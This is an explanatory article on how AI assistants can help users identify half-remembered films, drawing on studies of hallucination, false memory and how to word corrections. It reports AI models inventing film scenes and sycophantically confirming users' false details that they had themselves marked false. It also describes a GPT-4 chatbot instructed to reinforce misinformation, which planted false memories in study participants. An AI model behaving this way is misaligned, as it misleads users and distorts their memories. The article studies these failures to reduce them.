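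Invented scenes are harder to catch, because the film is real and its summary may not show whether it contains the scene. Dutta and colleagues chatted with 12 models about each of the 1,000 films and then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 41% of the films. Only about 12% of the films have one, so the models must have invented it for at least 29%. When the user repeated the claim, the share confirmed rose to 53%. After that second question, Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in 9% of the films and GPT-5 in 68%.

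In a second experiment, five models each wrote two true and two false statements about every film. When Dutta and colleagues asked the models to judge the statements, the models agreed with the original labels 91% to 95% of the time. Then a user told each model that two of its own false statements described the user's favourite scenes. DeepSeek's model went along with 65% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 59%, GPT-5 with 13%, Grok 4 with 11% and Claude Opus 4 with very few. In most cases where a model went along with a false statement, it had earlier marked the same statement as false. DeepSeek's model, for example, praised a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red hides in a laundry truck and gets caught, which never happens.

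A user with a false memory talks much like the user in that experiment, but believes what they are saying. The assistant should therefore run each check separately from the conversation, word it neutrally, such as "How do the two men escape?", and take the answer from a source. Asking for "the scene where they escape on a horse" can lead the model to make one up. The assistant should also doubt a perfect fit if it includes details that no source is likely to record, such as the colour of a minor character's coat.

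The best models fabricate less than they used to, but they still do it. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was only 4%. The measure reflects restraint more than knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8%.

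*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucination partly to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

### Models can recognise answers they can't produce

Someone looking for a lost film describes its content to get its name. Language models are worse at this than at going from name to content, the order most text about films follows. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked about each fact in both directions, with and without letting the model reason before answering. They also gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, to check whether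 it had stored the fact.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 could recall 83% of its stored facts in the direction of the original text and 74% in reverse. But in a multiple-choice test, reverse questions were no harder for any of the models, and easier for nine. With reasoning, the models built for it recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped most with reverse questions and obscure topics.

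These results support generating many candidates first and then checking each one separately. A model that can't produce a film's title from a description may still recognise the film once a search engine has found it.

Picking an answer from a list is easier than judging a single candidate, but the right film may not be on the list. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open-weight models definitions and asked for the word. In English, each model failed to produce 15% to 29% of the words in 21 attempts. The models could pick out most of these words from four options, and clear successes outnumbered clear failures by 11 to 1. But when the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models chose the replacement in 28% to 41% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. An assistant that compares candidates should therefore always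 include "none of these" as an option and check the winner against a source.

The search system also can't rely on a model's confidence. For one definition, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, although the word was "unilateralism", which it could pick out in the multiple-choice test. Xia and colleagues found that these models' stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing words they could name from words they couldn't. Newer models may do better, but a title that comes up in every attempt still needs to be checked against the cues.

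Users sometimes remember how a title begins, which can help a model a great deal. In the same study, giving the correct first letter raised the models' success on the failed English words by 50 percentage points more than trying again did. A wrong letter made them do worse than trying again. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit for factual questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Supplying the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors 16 open models made on answers longer than one token. But users can misremember the letter, as Brown and McNeill's students often did, so an assistant should look for titles both with and without that clue.

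### How many other films would fit?

Film B, which had the remembered scene and decade but the wrong actor, beat film A by nearly 8 to 1, but other films may fit just as well. Suppose the catalogue holds 70,000 films, of which one in a thousand has such a scene and one in five comes from that decade. If the two are independent, the number of other films that would match both by chance is about

70,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 14

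Nearly all of these would lack the actor too. With nothing else to separate them, film B is one of about 15 equally good candidates, so its chance of being right is at most one in 15. The chance is actually lower, because the user may also be wrong about the scene or the decade.

If the actor had also matched, we would expect only about 0.03 other films to fit (14 × 0.002). With the earlier match weights, and all the films equally likely at the start, the odds in the film's favour would then be 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

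An assistant can make this estimate roughly, without a database, by asking how many other films would fit the confirmed cues just as well. Hardly any films show two men escaping from the police on a tandem in an animal costume, while hundreds have a detective with a drinking problem.

By the same estimate, matching a second remembered scene would help most. If film B also contained another scene the user remembers, of a kind found in one film in a hundred, the expected number of rivals would fall from 14 to 0.14. Narrowing the catalogue would help too. If the user's account left only 5,000 possible films, perhaps because they saw the film at a large cinema when it was new, the expected number would fall from 14 to one.

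### One answer, a list, a question or none

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple rule for when to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

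A user given the wrong film title loses a few seconds watching a trailer. If that loss is a tenth of the benefit of the right title, the threshold for answering is only 9%. Film B has at most a one in fifteen chance (about 7%) of being right, so it is still below the threshold. A film that matched all three cues would be well above it.

Naming the wrong medicine could do serious harm. If that harm is a thousand times the benefit of a correct answer, the threshold is 99.9%, and the same 95% is far too low. The harm also depends on whether the user would notice the mistake. Someone who watches the wrong trailer will usually realise that it isn't their film, but someone looking for the tablets they took last year may mistake a similar name for the right one and take the wrong drug. If the user is trying to identify a person, the harm may fall on someone else, such as a man with the same name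 as a convicted fraudster. With a legal document, the user may discover the mistake only after a deadline has passed.

When wrong suggestions do little harm, the same rule determines how many titles to list. Each extra title takes a little of the user's time but adds its own chance of being right. Suppose four candidates have chances of 40%, 25%, 15% and 5%. With a threshold of 9%, the assistant should list the first three, which together have an 80% chance of including the right film, twice the chance of the best one alone. The list is more useful if its titles allow for different errors in the user's memory, for example one film that matches the remembered actor and another that matches the remembered scene.

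| State of the search | Film, book or song | Medicine, person or legal document |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate fits, and few others would by chance | Name it | Name it only after checking an official record, such as a prescription or the court's own copy |
| A few candidates fit about equally well | List them, with a detail that tells them apart | Don't ask the user to pick the name that looks familiar. Ask for a record |
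| Many candidates fit, and the user probably remembers something that would separate them | Ask one question | Ask, but use the answer only to find the right record |
| Nothing fits better than chance would allow | Say that the search failed | Say so, and suggest who holds the record, such as a pharmacist |

### When a question pays

Suppose three films are equally likely, and the assistant asks a question to which each film has a different answer. A completely reliable reply would identify the film, providing 1.58 bits of information (log₂ 3). If the user is right 80% of the time, and their errors are split evenly between the other two answers, the reply provides only 0.66 bits. It raises the probability of the film it points to from 33% to 80%.

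The information in a user's reply falls quickly as memory gets worse. At 60% reliability, the reply provides 0.21 bits. At 45%, the sitcom viewers' rate for minor details after three months, it would provide only 0.04 bits. An assistant should therefore ask about something the user is likely to remember, such as how the main story ended, and word the question so that it doesn't suggest an answer.

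When only three films are left, the assistant can usually list them instead of asking a question, and the user will probably recognise the right one. A question is useful when there are too many candidates to list and the reply would change what the assistant does next. Suppose the assistant has found all 15 films that share film B's pattern. A question that splits them eight to seven gives almost one bit of information on average if the reply is reliable. Asking whether the film was in black and white gives an average of 0.35 bits if only one of the 15 was, and nothing if they were all in colour.

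When a wrong answer could cause serious harm, asking about the user's memory is seldom enough. If the user is trying to identify a medicine, for example, even an 80% reliable reply would leave a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong one. Asking whether the user still has the box could be enough to identify the medicine.

### When to stop

When no candidate reaches the threshold and no question is likely to help, the assistant should admit that it hasn't found the item. This will happen fairly often, because even pooled searches miss many of the right items, and checking the candidates can't find an item that isn't among them.

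An admission of failure is more useful if it lists the searches the assistant tried and the closest candidates, with the cue each one failed to match. The user can then correct a detail or take the request to a forum without starting again. The assistant has to check these near misses as carefully as it would an answer. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which models declined to answer a question about something invented, and found that 11 contained false claims about something related.

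## How to ask about a doubtful detail without changing the memory

A question can supply details the user never remembered. People who receive misleading information after an event often later report it as part of the event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. An assistant that asks about a doubtful detail can therefore make the user more confident in it, even though the detail is no more likely to be true.

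### What the wording of a question can add

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead, and didn't ask the last 50 about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed into" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who hadn't been asked about speed.

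Neither question mentioned glass. The students who heard "smashed" seem to have remembered a worse crash, and glass usually breaks in a bad crash. So a question about one detail can change the answer about another. If an assistant asks how the monster in a film killed people, the user may later remember a gorier film than the one they saw.

*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes a later experiment on questions that take a false detail for granted. In it, 150 students watched a three-minute film shot from inside a car that hits a pram. All answered 40 ordinary questions, and two groups of 50 also answered five questions about things that weren't in the film. A week later, everyone answered direct questions about those five things.

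| Extra questions just after the film | Example | "Yes" answers a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.4% |
| Direct questions | "Did you see a school bus in the film?" | 15.6% |
| Questions that presuppose the thing | "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" | 29.2% |

The presupposing questions more than tripled the rate of false reports. The rate also rose for all five direct questions, but that effect is less certain. The test Loftus used for her other comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.10 when applied to the published percentages. The most plausible detail was also the easiest to plant. A man pushes the baby carriage in the film, but 54% of the students who had heard a question about "the woman who was pushing the carriage" later said they had seen her.

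Numbers in a question can have a similar effect. Loftus showed 40 students a video of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, then asked about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students who had been asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.9. Only a tenth of each group gave the number from their question, so most hadn't simply copied it. An assistant that asks "Was this in the 1970s?" could shift the user's estimate of the date in the same way, even if the user doesn't answer yes.

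Suggesting a true detail also affects what people remember. In another of Loftus's experiments, 53% of students remembered a stop sign that was in the film if an earlier question had mentioned it, compared with 35% if it hadn't. So when a user agrees with a detail that the assistant mentioned first, the assistant can't tell how much of the agreement comes from memory.

Those participants were students watching short films, but a Dutch study found something similar in soldiers returning from Afghanistan. According to SADO's *False Memories Study* (2013), a summary from a US public defender's office, the researchers gave 249 soldiers false information about a missile strike on their base. Seven months later, 26% said they had experienced the strike, although none had said so at the first interview. Discover's *When Trick Questions Become False Memories* points out that the false information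 came in a question, not a statement. The soldiers may have confused the strike with real attacks, just as someone who watches many films could confuse a suggested scene with one they have seen.

Planted details can last. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed 342 people slides of two thefts, then gave them a written account with some details wrong. For example, one thief hid behind a tree in the slides but behind a door in the account. When retested a year and a half later, people still had about half of their false memories, the same proportion as for true memories.

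Scientific American's *How Long Will a Lie Last?* reports that, overall, people chose the true detail 61% of the time on the first test and the planted one 31%. The other 8% of choices were a third option, such as a car, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the account. Later, the figures were 45%, 39% and 16%. Some of the later choices must have been guesses. If people who guess pick each option equally often, we can correct for guessing by subtracting the third option's share from each of the other two. True memories then fall from 53% to 29%, while planted ones stay at 23%. Since only half of the original false memories persisted, new ones must have replaced the rest, perhaps because people forgot the slide but still remembered the account.

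Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a false suggestion damages the original memory or only changes what people report. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza left the suggested item out of the final test, so people chose between the true item and a new one. Those who had received the false suggestion did about as well as those who hadn't, so the original memory seemed to have survived. Later studies found only slight damage. An assistant that has mentioned a wrong detail may therefore still be able to recover the true one by asking an open question that doesn't repeat the wrong one.

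Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, review half a century of this research. People accept misinformation more readily long after the event, and when they encounter it several times. Both are likely in a film search. The user may have seen the film 20 years ago, and an assistant that summarises the clues in every reply will repeat any detail it has added.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

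In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the misinformation effect with a language model. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

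The second group answered the questions in an online survey, and the third answered them to a chatbot that simply asked one after another. The fourth talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that people accepted.

| Questioning before the test | Accepted on the same day | Accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
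| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot without comments | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the false details. If someone agreed that the robbers had come by car, GPT-4 told them they were correct and often added details. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that this answer didn't match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo, though none of the robbers had one.

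The comments seem to have done more harm than the chat format. The chatbot without comments didn't differ significantly from the survey (p = 0.59), but adding comments raised the rate from 26.8% to 36.4% (p = 0.04). People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as those who went straight to the test, and they were still more confident a week later.

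The gap between those two groups shrank from 26 percentage points to 16 over the week because the rate among people who had received no misleading questions nearly doubled, while the GPT-4 group's rate stayed the same. The memory test may have caused part of that rise, because it included direct questions about things like the tattoo. That would fit the small increase after Loftus's direct questions.

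We can't use the 36.4% figure to estimate how often an ordinary assistant would plant a false detail in a film search, because nobody would instruct that assistant to confirm falsehoods. Participants also believed they were talking to a police chatbot, which may have given its comments more authority. But they had watched the robbery only minutes before, and a user's memory of an old film is probably weaker and easier to change.

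The effect of confirming an answer is the part of the result most likely to carry over to known-item search. Suppose an assistant suspects the film is *Armageddon* and asks what the oil drillers did in space. If the user gives an answer that fits and the assistant replies "Great memory, that matches perfectly", it does much the same thing as the GPT-4 chatbot. The assistant should record the answer and wait until it has finished asking questions before saying whether the answer fits.

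Some of the same researchers added an honest chatbot for comparison in a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). After reading an article, 180 people were assigned to discuss it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, read an honest or a misleading summary, or do neither. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest true ones. The study tested memory for an article immediately afterwards, so it supports the earlier result but does not replicate it.

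A chatbot can also help people remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 adults a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered questions from a chatbot that wasn't designed to mislead, a third answered questions from a person, and a third weren't questioned. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group gave an average of 57 correct details, the group questioned by a person gave 52, and the unquestioned group gave 38. The chatbot group's accounts were also slightly more accurate than the unquestioned group's, at 89% against 85%. The benefit came from recalling the event soon after seeing it, which is no longer possible for someone who saw a film ten years ago. But the result suggests that a chatbot can question people without making their accounts less accurate.

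Asking more questions can also produce more false details. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, had 78 children aged six to eight watch a video and answer questions about it. About half answered questions written by ChatGPT and asked by a researcher. The rest answered questions that untrained interviewers made up themselves. The children gave less false information in response to ChatGPT's questions, but only because it asked fewer of them; the amount per question didn't differ. An assistant that asks ten questions about a film will therefore probably collect more wrong details than one that asks two.

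### An order for the questions

Once an assistant has mentioned a detail, it can't find out what the user would have said without hearing it. It should therefore start with questions that give away as little as possible, and name a film only at the end. For the Laurel and Hardy request, the order could be:

1. **Free recall.** "Is there anything else you remember, even if it seems minor? It's fine if not."
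2. **An open question about one part.** "You said they kick a few people. What do you remember about those people?"
3. **Neutral alternatives.** "Could you hear people talking, was it silent, or don't you remember?"
4. **A named candidate.** "Could it have been *Another Fine Mess*, or does that not seem right?"

The assistant doesn't need to ask all four questions. The user's first message is already a free recall, and the assistant can often go straight to a candidate. But if it needs an answer from an earlier step, it should ask for that answer before moving to a later step.

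Police interviewers use a similar order. *The Segmented Interview* (2025) describes the UK's PEACE interview model, in which witnesses first say everything they can without interruption. Interviewers then ask follow-up questions, partly because witnesses leave out things they think are unimportant. People searching for a film probably do this too. For example, they may not mention that it had subtitles because they don't expect that to help.

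The best-known method for getting more out of free recall is the cognitive interview, which Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the surroundings and their feelings at the time, and to report everything, however trivial. The interviewer may also ask the witness to recount the events in a different order or from another person's viewpoint. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Günter Köhnken and colleagues found that the method produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews and somewhat more wrong ones. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for ordinary ones. A 2010 meta-analysis by Amina Memon and colleagues also found a large gain in correct details and a small increase in errors.

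For a film search, the most useful technique is to ask the user to recall the surroundings. The question "Where were you when you saw it, and who was with you?" adds no details about the film, and the answer may help to date the viewing. Asking the user to describe the film from another character's viewpoint is riskier because they may imagine things they never saw, and Devitt and colleagues found that imagining an event made people more likely to accept it as real. The full method also takes time and a trained interviewer, and most studies of it tested memories far more recent than a childhood film.

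Interviewers differ on whether people should report details they doubt. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* (2025), interviewers asked people to recall everything they were confident was accurate. That makes sense when a wrong detail could send someone to prison. In a film search, a rare detail is useful even if the user is probably wrong about it, so an assistant should ask for doubtful details too and ask which ones are guesses.

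When the assistant moves on to a particular detail, it should repeat the user's own words. Sun and colleagues recommend questions such as "You mentioned [detail]. Tell me more about that." They rank yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions lower because these get short answers and encourage guessing. Questions that contain details the person hasn't mentioned rank last, and Sun and colleagues advise against them altogether.

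Even a list of options can affect the answer. Loftus describes asking people how many other headache products they had tried. When the question offered "1? 2? 3?" as examples, the average answer was 3.3. When it offered "1? 5? 10?", the average was 5.2. An assistant that needs a date should first ask "Roughly when do you think it was made?" If it has to offer options, they should cover the whole plausible range and include "something else" and "don't know". Without "don't know", someone who remembers nothing about the date has to guess, and the assistant may treat the guess as a memory.

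The next table shows rewrites of three leading questions. The first is for the Laurel and Hardy request, the second for *War of the Worlds*, and the third for the user who thought an adventurer in a comedy was Bill Pullman.

| Leading question | What it suggests | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| "What did the police do when the horse rode off?" | That the guards were police, and that the animal was a horse | "What happened after they got on the bicycle?" |
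| "Did the machines have three long legs?" | The best-known feature of the film the assistant has in mind | "What do you remember about how the machines moved?" |
| "Could the actor have been Bill Paxton?" | Another actor's name and face | "Apart from the name, what do you remember about the actor?" |

Neutral questions may get less specific answers, but those answers are better evidence. If a user says without prompting that the machines walked on three legs, the match counts fully in favour of *War of the Worlds*, but it should count for much less if they only agree with the assistant's suggestion.

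### Good and bad questions in search

Information retrieval researchers have mostly judged clarifying questions by whether they improve the search. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, a large user study, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that high-quality questions helped people find relevant information and made them more satisfied. Low-quality and middling questions did harm, and users may have been better off with no questions at all. In *Do Images Clarify?*, Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) describe a follow-up study in which people began to lose trust in a search system that opened with poor questions. An assistant should therefore ask its best question first, rather than starting with easy ones about genre or language.

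Most of this research involves ordinary web searches, in which people usually know what they want. Someone looking for a wedding dress can answer "What style would you like?" without having to remember anything, but someone trying to identify a film may not know the answer to a clear question, or may answer it wrongly. No study seems to have measured whether the questions people ask in tip-of-the-tongue forums help solve more requests, so the web results are only a rough guide.

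Siro and colleagues gave 73 people clarifying questions on topics such as roofs and trees, with and without images. People's answers to the text-only questions led to better search results because they wrote more, even though they strongly preferred the questions with images.

In a film search, an assistant that generates a picture of a half-remembered robot and asks "Did it look like this?" could also replace the user's memory of the robot with its own picture. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at photographs and later saw versions that an AI system had altered, such as one in which a woman was now smiling. Many then remembered the altered version as the original.

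### "Was it this one?"

People can usually recognise far more than they can recall. A user who has tried for years to think of a title may know it at once on seeing the film's poster. Showing the user the candidate is usually the best final test, also because the user is often the only person who can confirm the answer. But a plausible film can also feel familiar to a user who has never seen it.

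Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) showed in *Face/Off* how easily people form false memories of films. They asked 436 people about six remakes each, including two invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith. On average, 49% said they had seen an invented remake, seen clips of it, or heard of it. About 43% said this of an invented *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt, nearly as many as for the real remake of *Total Recall*. A one- or two-sentence description produced as many false memories as a faked video clip.

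This result shows that "Have you heard of this film?" is a poor question, because the assistant needs to know whether it is the film the user remembers. It doesn't mean that half of all users would confirm the wrong film. Many participants may only have thought they had heard of the remake, and had no particular scene in mind to compare it with. The highest rate, 73%, was for an invented *Captain Marvel* remake, which people could easily have confused with the real 2019 film.

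Before showing a promising candidate, the assistant can ask the user for a new detail it can check. In *Another Fine Mess*, Laurel and Hardy ride their tandem into a tunnel, meet a train, and come out riding one wheel each. The user didn't mention this. If the assistant asks what happened after they got on the bicycle, and the user replies "I think they went into a tunnel", the film is almost certainly the right one. The same reply is very weak evidence if the user has already read the plot.

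Invented numbers can illustrate why the assistant should ask for new details before showing the plot. Suppose 90% of users would say yes to the right film after reading its plot, and 30% would say yes to a similar wrong one. A yes provides log₂(0.9/0.3), or 1.58 bits, of evidence for the film. Suppose also that 40% of users could add a new detail that matches the right film before seeing the plot, and that such a detail would match a wrong film only 1% of the time. A match provides log₂(0.4/0.01), or 5.32 bits. If the user can't add a matching detail, the candidate loses only 0.72 bits, so the assistant should still show it.

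When it does show candidates, the assistant should say that the right film may not be among them. In a 1981 experiment by Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine, witnesses to a staged act of vandalism viewed a police lineup that didn't include the culprit. Of those whose instructions implied that he was there, 78% picked an innocent person, compared with 33% of those told he might not be. An assistant that says "I found it! It's this one, isn't it?" invites the same mistake by implying that the right film is there.

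Describing something can also make it harder to recognise, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who had described a robber from a video were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than people who had done an unrelated task. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014, the difference was 4 points if people wrote the description straight after the video, and 16 points if they waited 20 minutes and wrote it shortly before the lineup.

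A film search is closer to the second version, because the user describes the film long after seeing it and looks at candidates soon after describing it. But the evidence mainly concerns faces, and one study found no such effect for cars. There is little reason to think describing a plot stops people from recognising it, and an assistant can't search without a description anyway. But it can avoid pressing the user for every feature of an actor's face, especially since the effect seems to be larger when people have to guess. Describing a face may also make people more reluctant to pick anyone, so if a user has just given a long description and then rejects a photograph, the assistant shouldn't rule the actor out.

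If the user says yes to a suggested film, the assistant can ask what they recognise. "Yes, and the wheels come apart in the tunnel!" is strong evidence if the assistant hasn't mentioned the tunnel. "Yes, the costume and the bicycle" only repeats what the user already said, so the assistant could suggest watching the scene before they settle on the film.

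## How to tell the user that a detail was wrong

If the user was looking for *Another Fine Mess*, they were wrong about the horse, and the assistant has to decide whether to say so. The little evidence available suggests that people would rather be told, though the assistant could just give the title, since the user asked only for the film.

### The one study of the question

*Clarifying False Memories in Voice-based Search* (Kiesel et al., 2019) compared four ways for a voice assistant to answer a request that contains a false memory. Bahrami's master's thesis slides, *Query Clarification in Voice Search* (2018), give the wording used in what appears to be the same experiment.

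| Type of reply | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| No correction | "Sorry, I don't know that one!" |
| Silent correction | The answer to a corrected request, with no mention of the change |
| Negative correction | "Sorry, I don't know that one, but..." |
| Positive correction | "You probably mean..." |

People were more satisfied when the assistant told them it had corrected a detail and what the correction was. They even preferred a failed correction to no attempt. Tone also mattered, and Bahrami recommends a positive one.

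Only 12 people took part, according to the slides. Each tried 14 tasks on a mock-up for Amazon's Alexa and rated every reply for helpfulness, predictability, clarity and pleasantness. The 672 ratings cover seven combinations, because the assistant sometimes changed the false detail and sometimes a different one. If the tasks were evenly divided, each combination came up in 24 conversations.

The participants also got their false memories from a task sheet. One task was to find a controversial 1990s book about race that the participant supposedly remembered as "The something Factor". Nobody was corrected about a memory of their own, so the study may underestimate how much a blunt correction annoys people. It also measured satisfaction, and someone can be satisfied with a polite guess that sends them to the wrong book. The study predates long conversations with language models, and people's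 expectations of an assistant have probably changed since.

### Why a silent correction is a poor choice

If the assistant replies only, "That's *Another Fine Mess*," the user will probably assume that the film has a horse costume in it. If they then look up a picture and see a wildebeest, they may reject the right film. If the assistant has found the wrong film, the user may accept it without looking further, because nothing warned them that one of their details didn't match. The reply is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell whether the assistant corrected a mistake or ignored a clue.

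Jung and Gonen noticed a similar problem when they asked models about invented terms. Some models answered about a real term with a similar name and didn't mention the switch, which Jung and Gonen think users are likely to overlook. A user asking about a medicine could then read the dosage for the wrong drug.

Web search engines have told users about corrections for years. When Google corrects a spelling, it shows the corrected words above the results, with a link to search for the original ones. A voice assistant can't show a link, which is partly why Kiesel and colleagues studied spoken corrections. In a text conversation, one sentence can state the correction and offer to search for the original detail.

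If the assistant just starts talking about the wildebeest, the user may also come to believe that they remembered one.

### Agreeing too easily and correcting too much

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In a film search, a sycophantic assistant would say that *Another Fine Mess* has a horse in it because the user said so. Some of the models Dutta and colleagues tested in 2025 behaved similarly, praising scenes that the same models had earlier marked as false.

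Newer tests have found the problem in questions that assume something false. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions to a small language model that runs on people's own devices, and the model invented answers to 69% of them. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. The reported gaps imply that three other small models invented answers only 7% to 26% of the time, so a small model can do much better.

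A model's confidence says little about whether a question contains a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers distinguished the two halves at or only slightly above chance. An assistant therefore has to check the user's details against a source even when it is confident in its answer.

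But checking can also lead the assistant to tell users that true details are false. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for catching false premises and found that the methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false premises in questions built from Wikidata, but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of the true premises. The models often rejected a premise just because they couldn't confirm it.

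Because most of what users remember is true, even a fairly good checker can reject more true details than false ones. Suppose users give 100 details and seven are false, the upper end of the error rate that Diamond and colleagues found. A checker as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash was on the Wikidata questions would catch six or seven of the false details but also reject about 22 of the 93 true ones, so more than three quarters of its corrections would be wrong.

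Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false premise in only about 13. With that mix, models scored best when they answered without looking for false premises. In a film search, an assistant still has to check details to compare candidates. But when a source doesn't mention a detail, the assistant should say so instead of calling the detail wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

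OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend. Someone who asks for a film with a horse costume wants the film they saw, even if the costume was of a different animal.

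According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". An assistant that corrects a detail in the user's request without telling them falls short of this. Under the Spec, models should also strengthen people's "ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", which is a good reason to let the user decide whether the film is the one they were looking for.

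Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, refers to "high standards of honesty" and to "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity". Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be truthful and considerate, but principles this general don't settle how to word a correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

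Models also don't always follow the guidelines. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover the whole Spec, so a model could handle corrections better or worse than its score suggests.

### A form of words

For the Laurel and Hardy request, the assistant could write:

> I think this is *Another Fine Mess*, a Laurel and Hardy short from 1930. It's in black and white, and two people in an animal costume escape from the police on a tandem. The animal is a wildebeest, though, not a horse or a mule. Most two-person costumes are horses, so it would be easy to remember it as one. Does it look like the clip you saw?

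The reply names the film, identifies which details fit and which one doesn't, suggests a reason for the mistake, and lets the user decide. It opens with the film because the user asked for it and because the participants in the voice study cared about tone. The sentence about the wildebeest is deliberately plain.

The best evidence for plain wording comes from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which tested how well people understand corrections from language models. The 300 participants, who spoke English, German or Chinese, each read five replies to students who had asked for study resources and mentioned something false. Depending on the participant's group, the replies called the statement false, only hinted at a problem, agreed first and then hinted, or only agreed.

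Among English and German speakers, only the explicit corrections reliably made people doubt the false statements. Even after those, people rated the statements inaccurate less than half the time (47% in English and 44% in German), compared with 29% in both languages after hints. The length of the replies probably didn't help, since replies to requests like these averaged about 47 lines and only two or three lines contained any correction.

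The Chinese speakers, however, changed their beliefs significantly only after replies that agreed first and then hinted. If participants were evenly divided, each group had only about 25 people per language, so this difference may be due to chance. The participants were also rating exam facts, which people probably give up more easily than a childhood memory. For English at least, the results favour "The animal is a wildebeest, though" over something like "The costume is a little different from the one you describe."

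Models often do the reverse. When the seven models in that study answered requests for information that contained a false statement, 29% of their replies (60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro) mixed agreement with correction, and most models tended to put the agreement first. The suggested reply about Laurel and Hardy also starts with agreement, but only about the details that were right. It doesn't praise the user's memory or say that the costume was "basically a horse".

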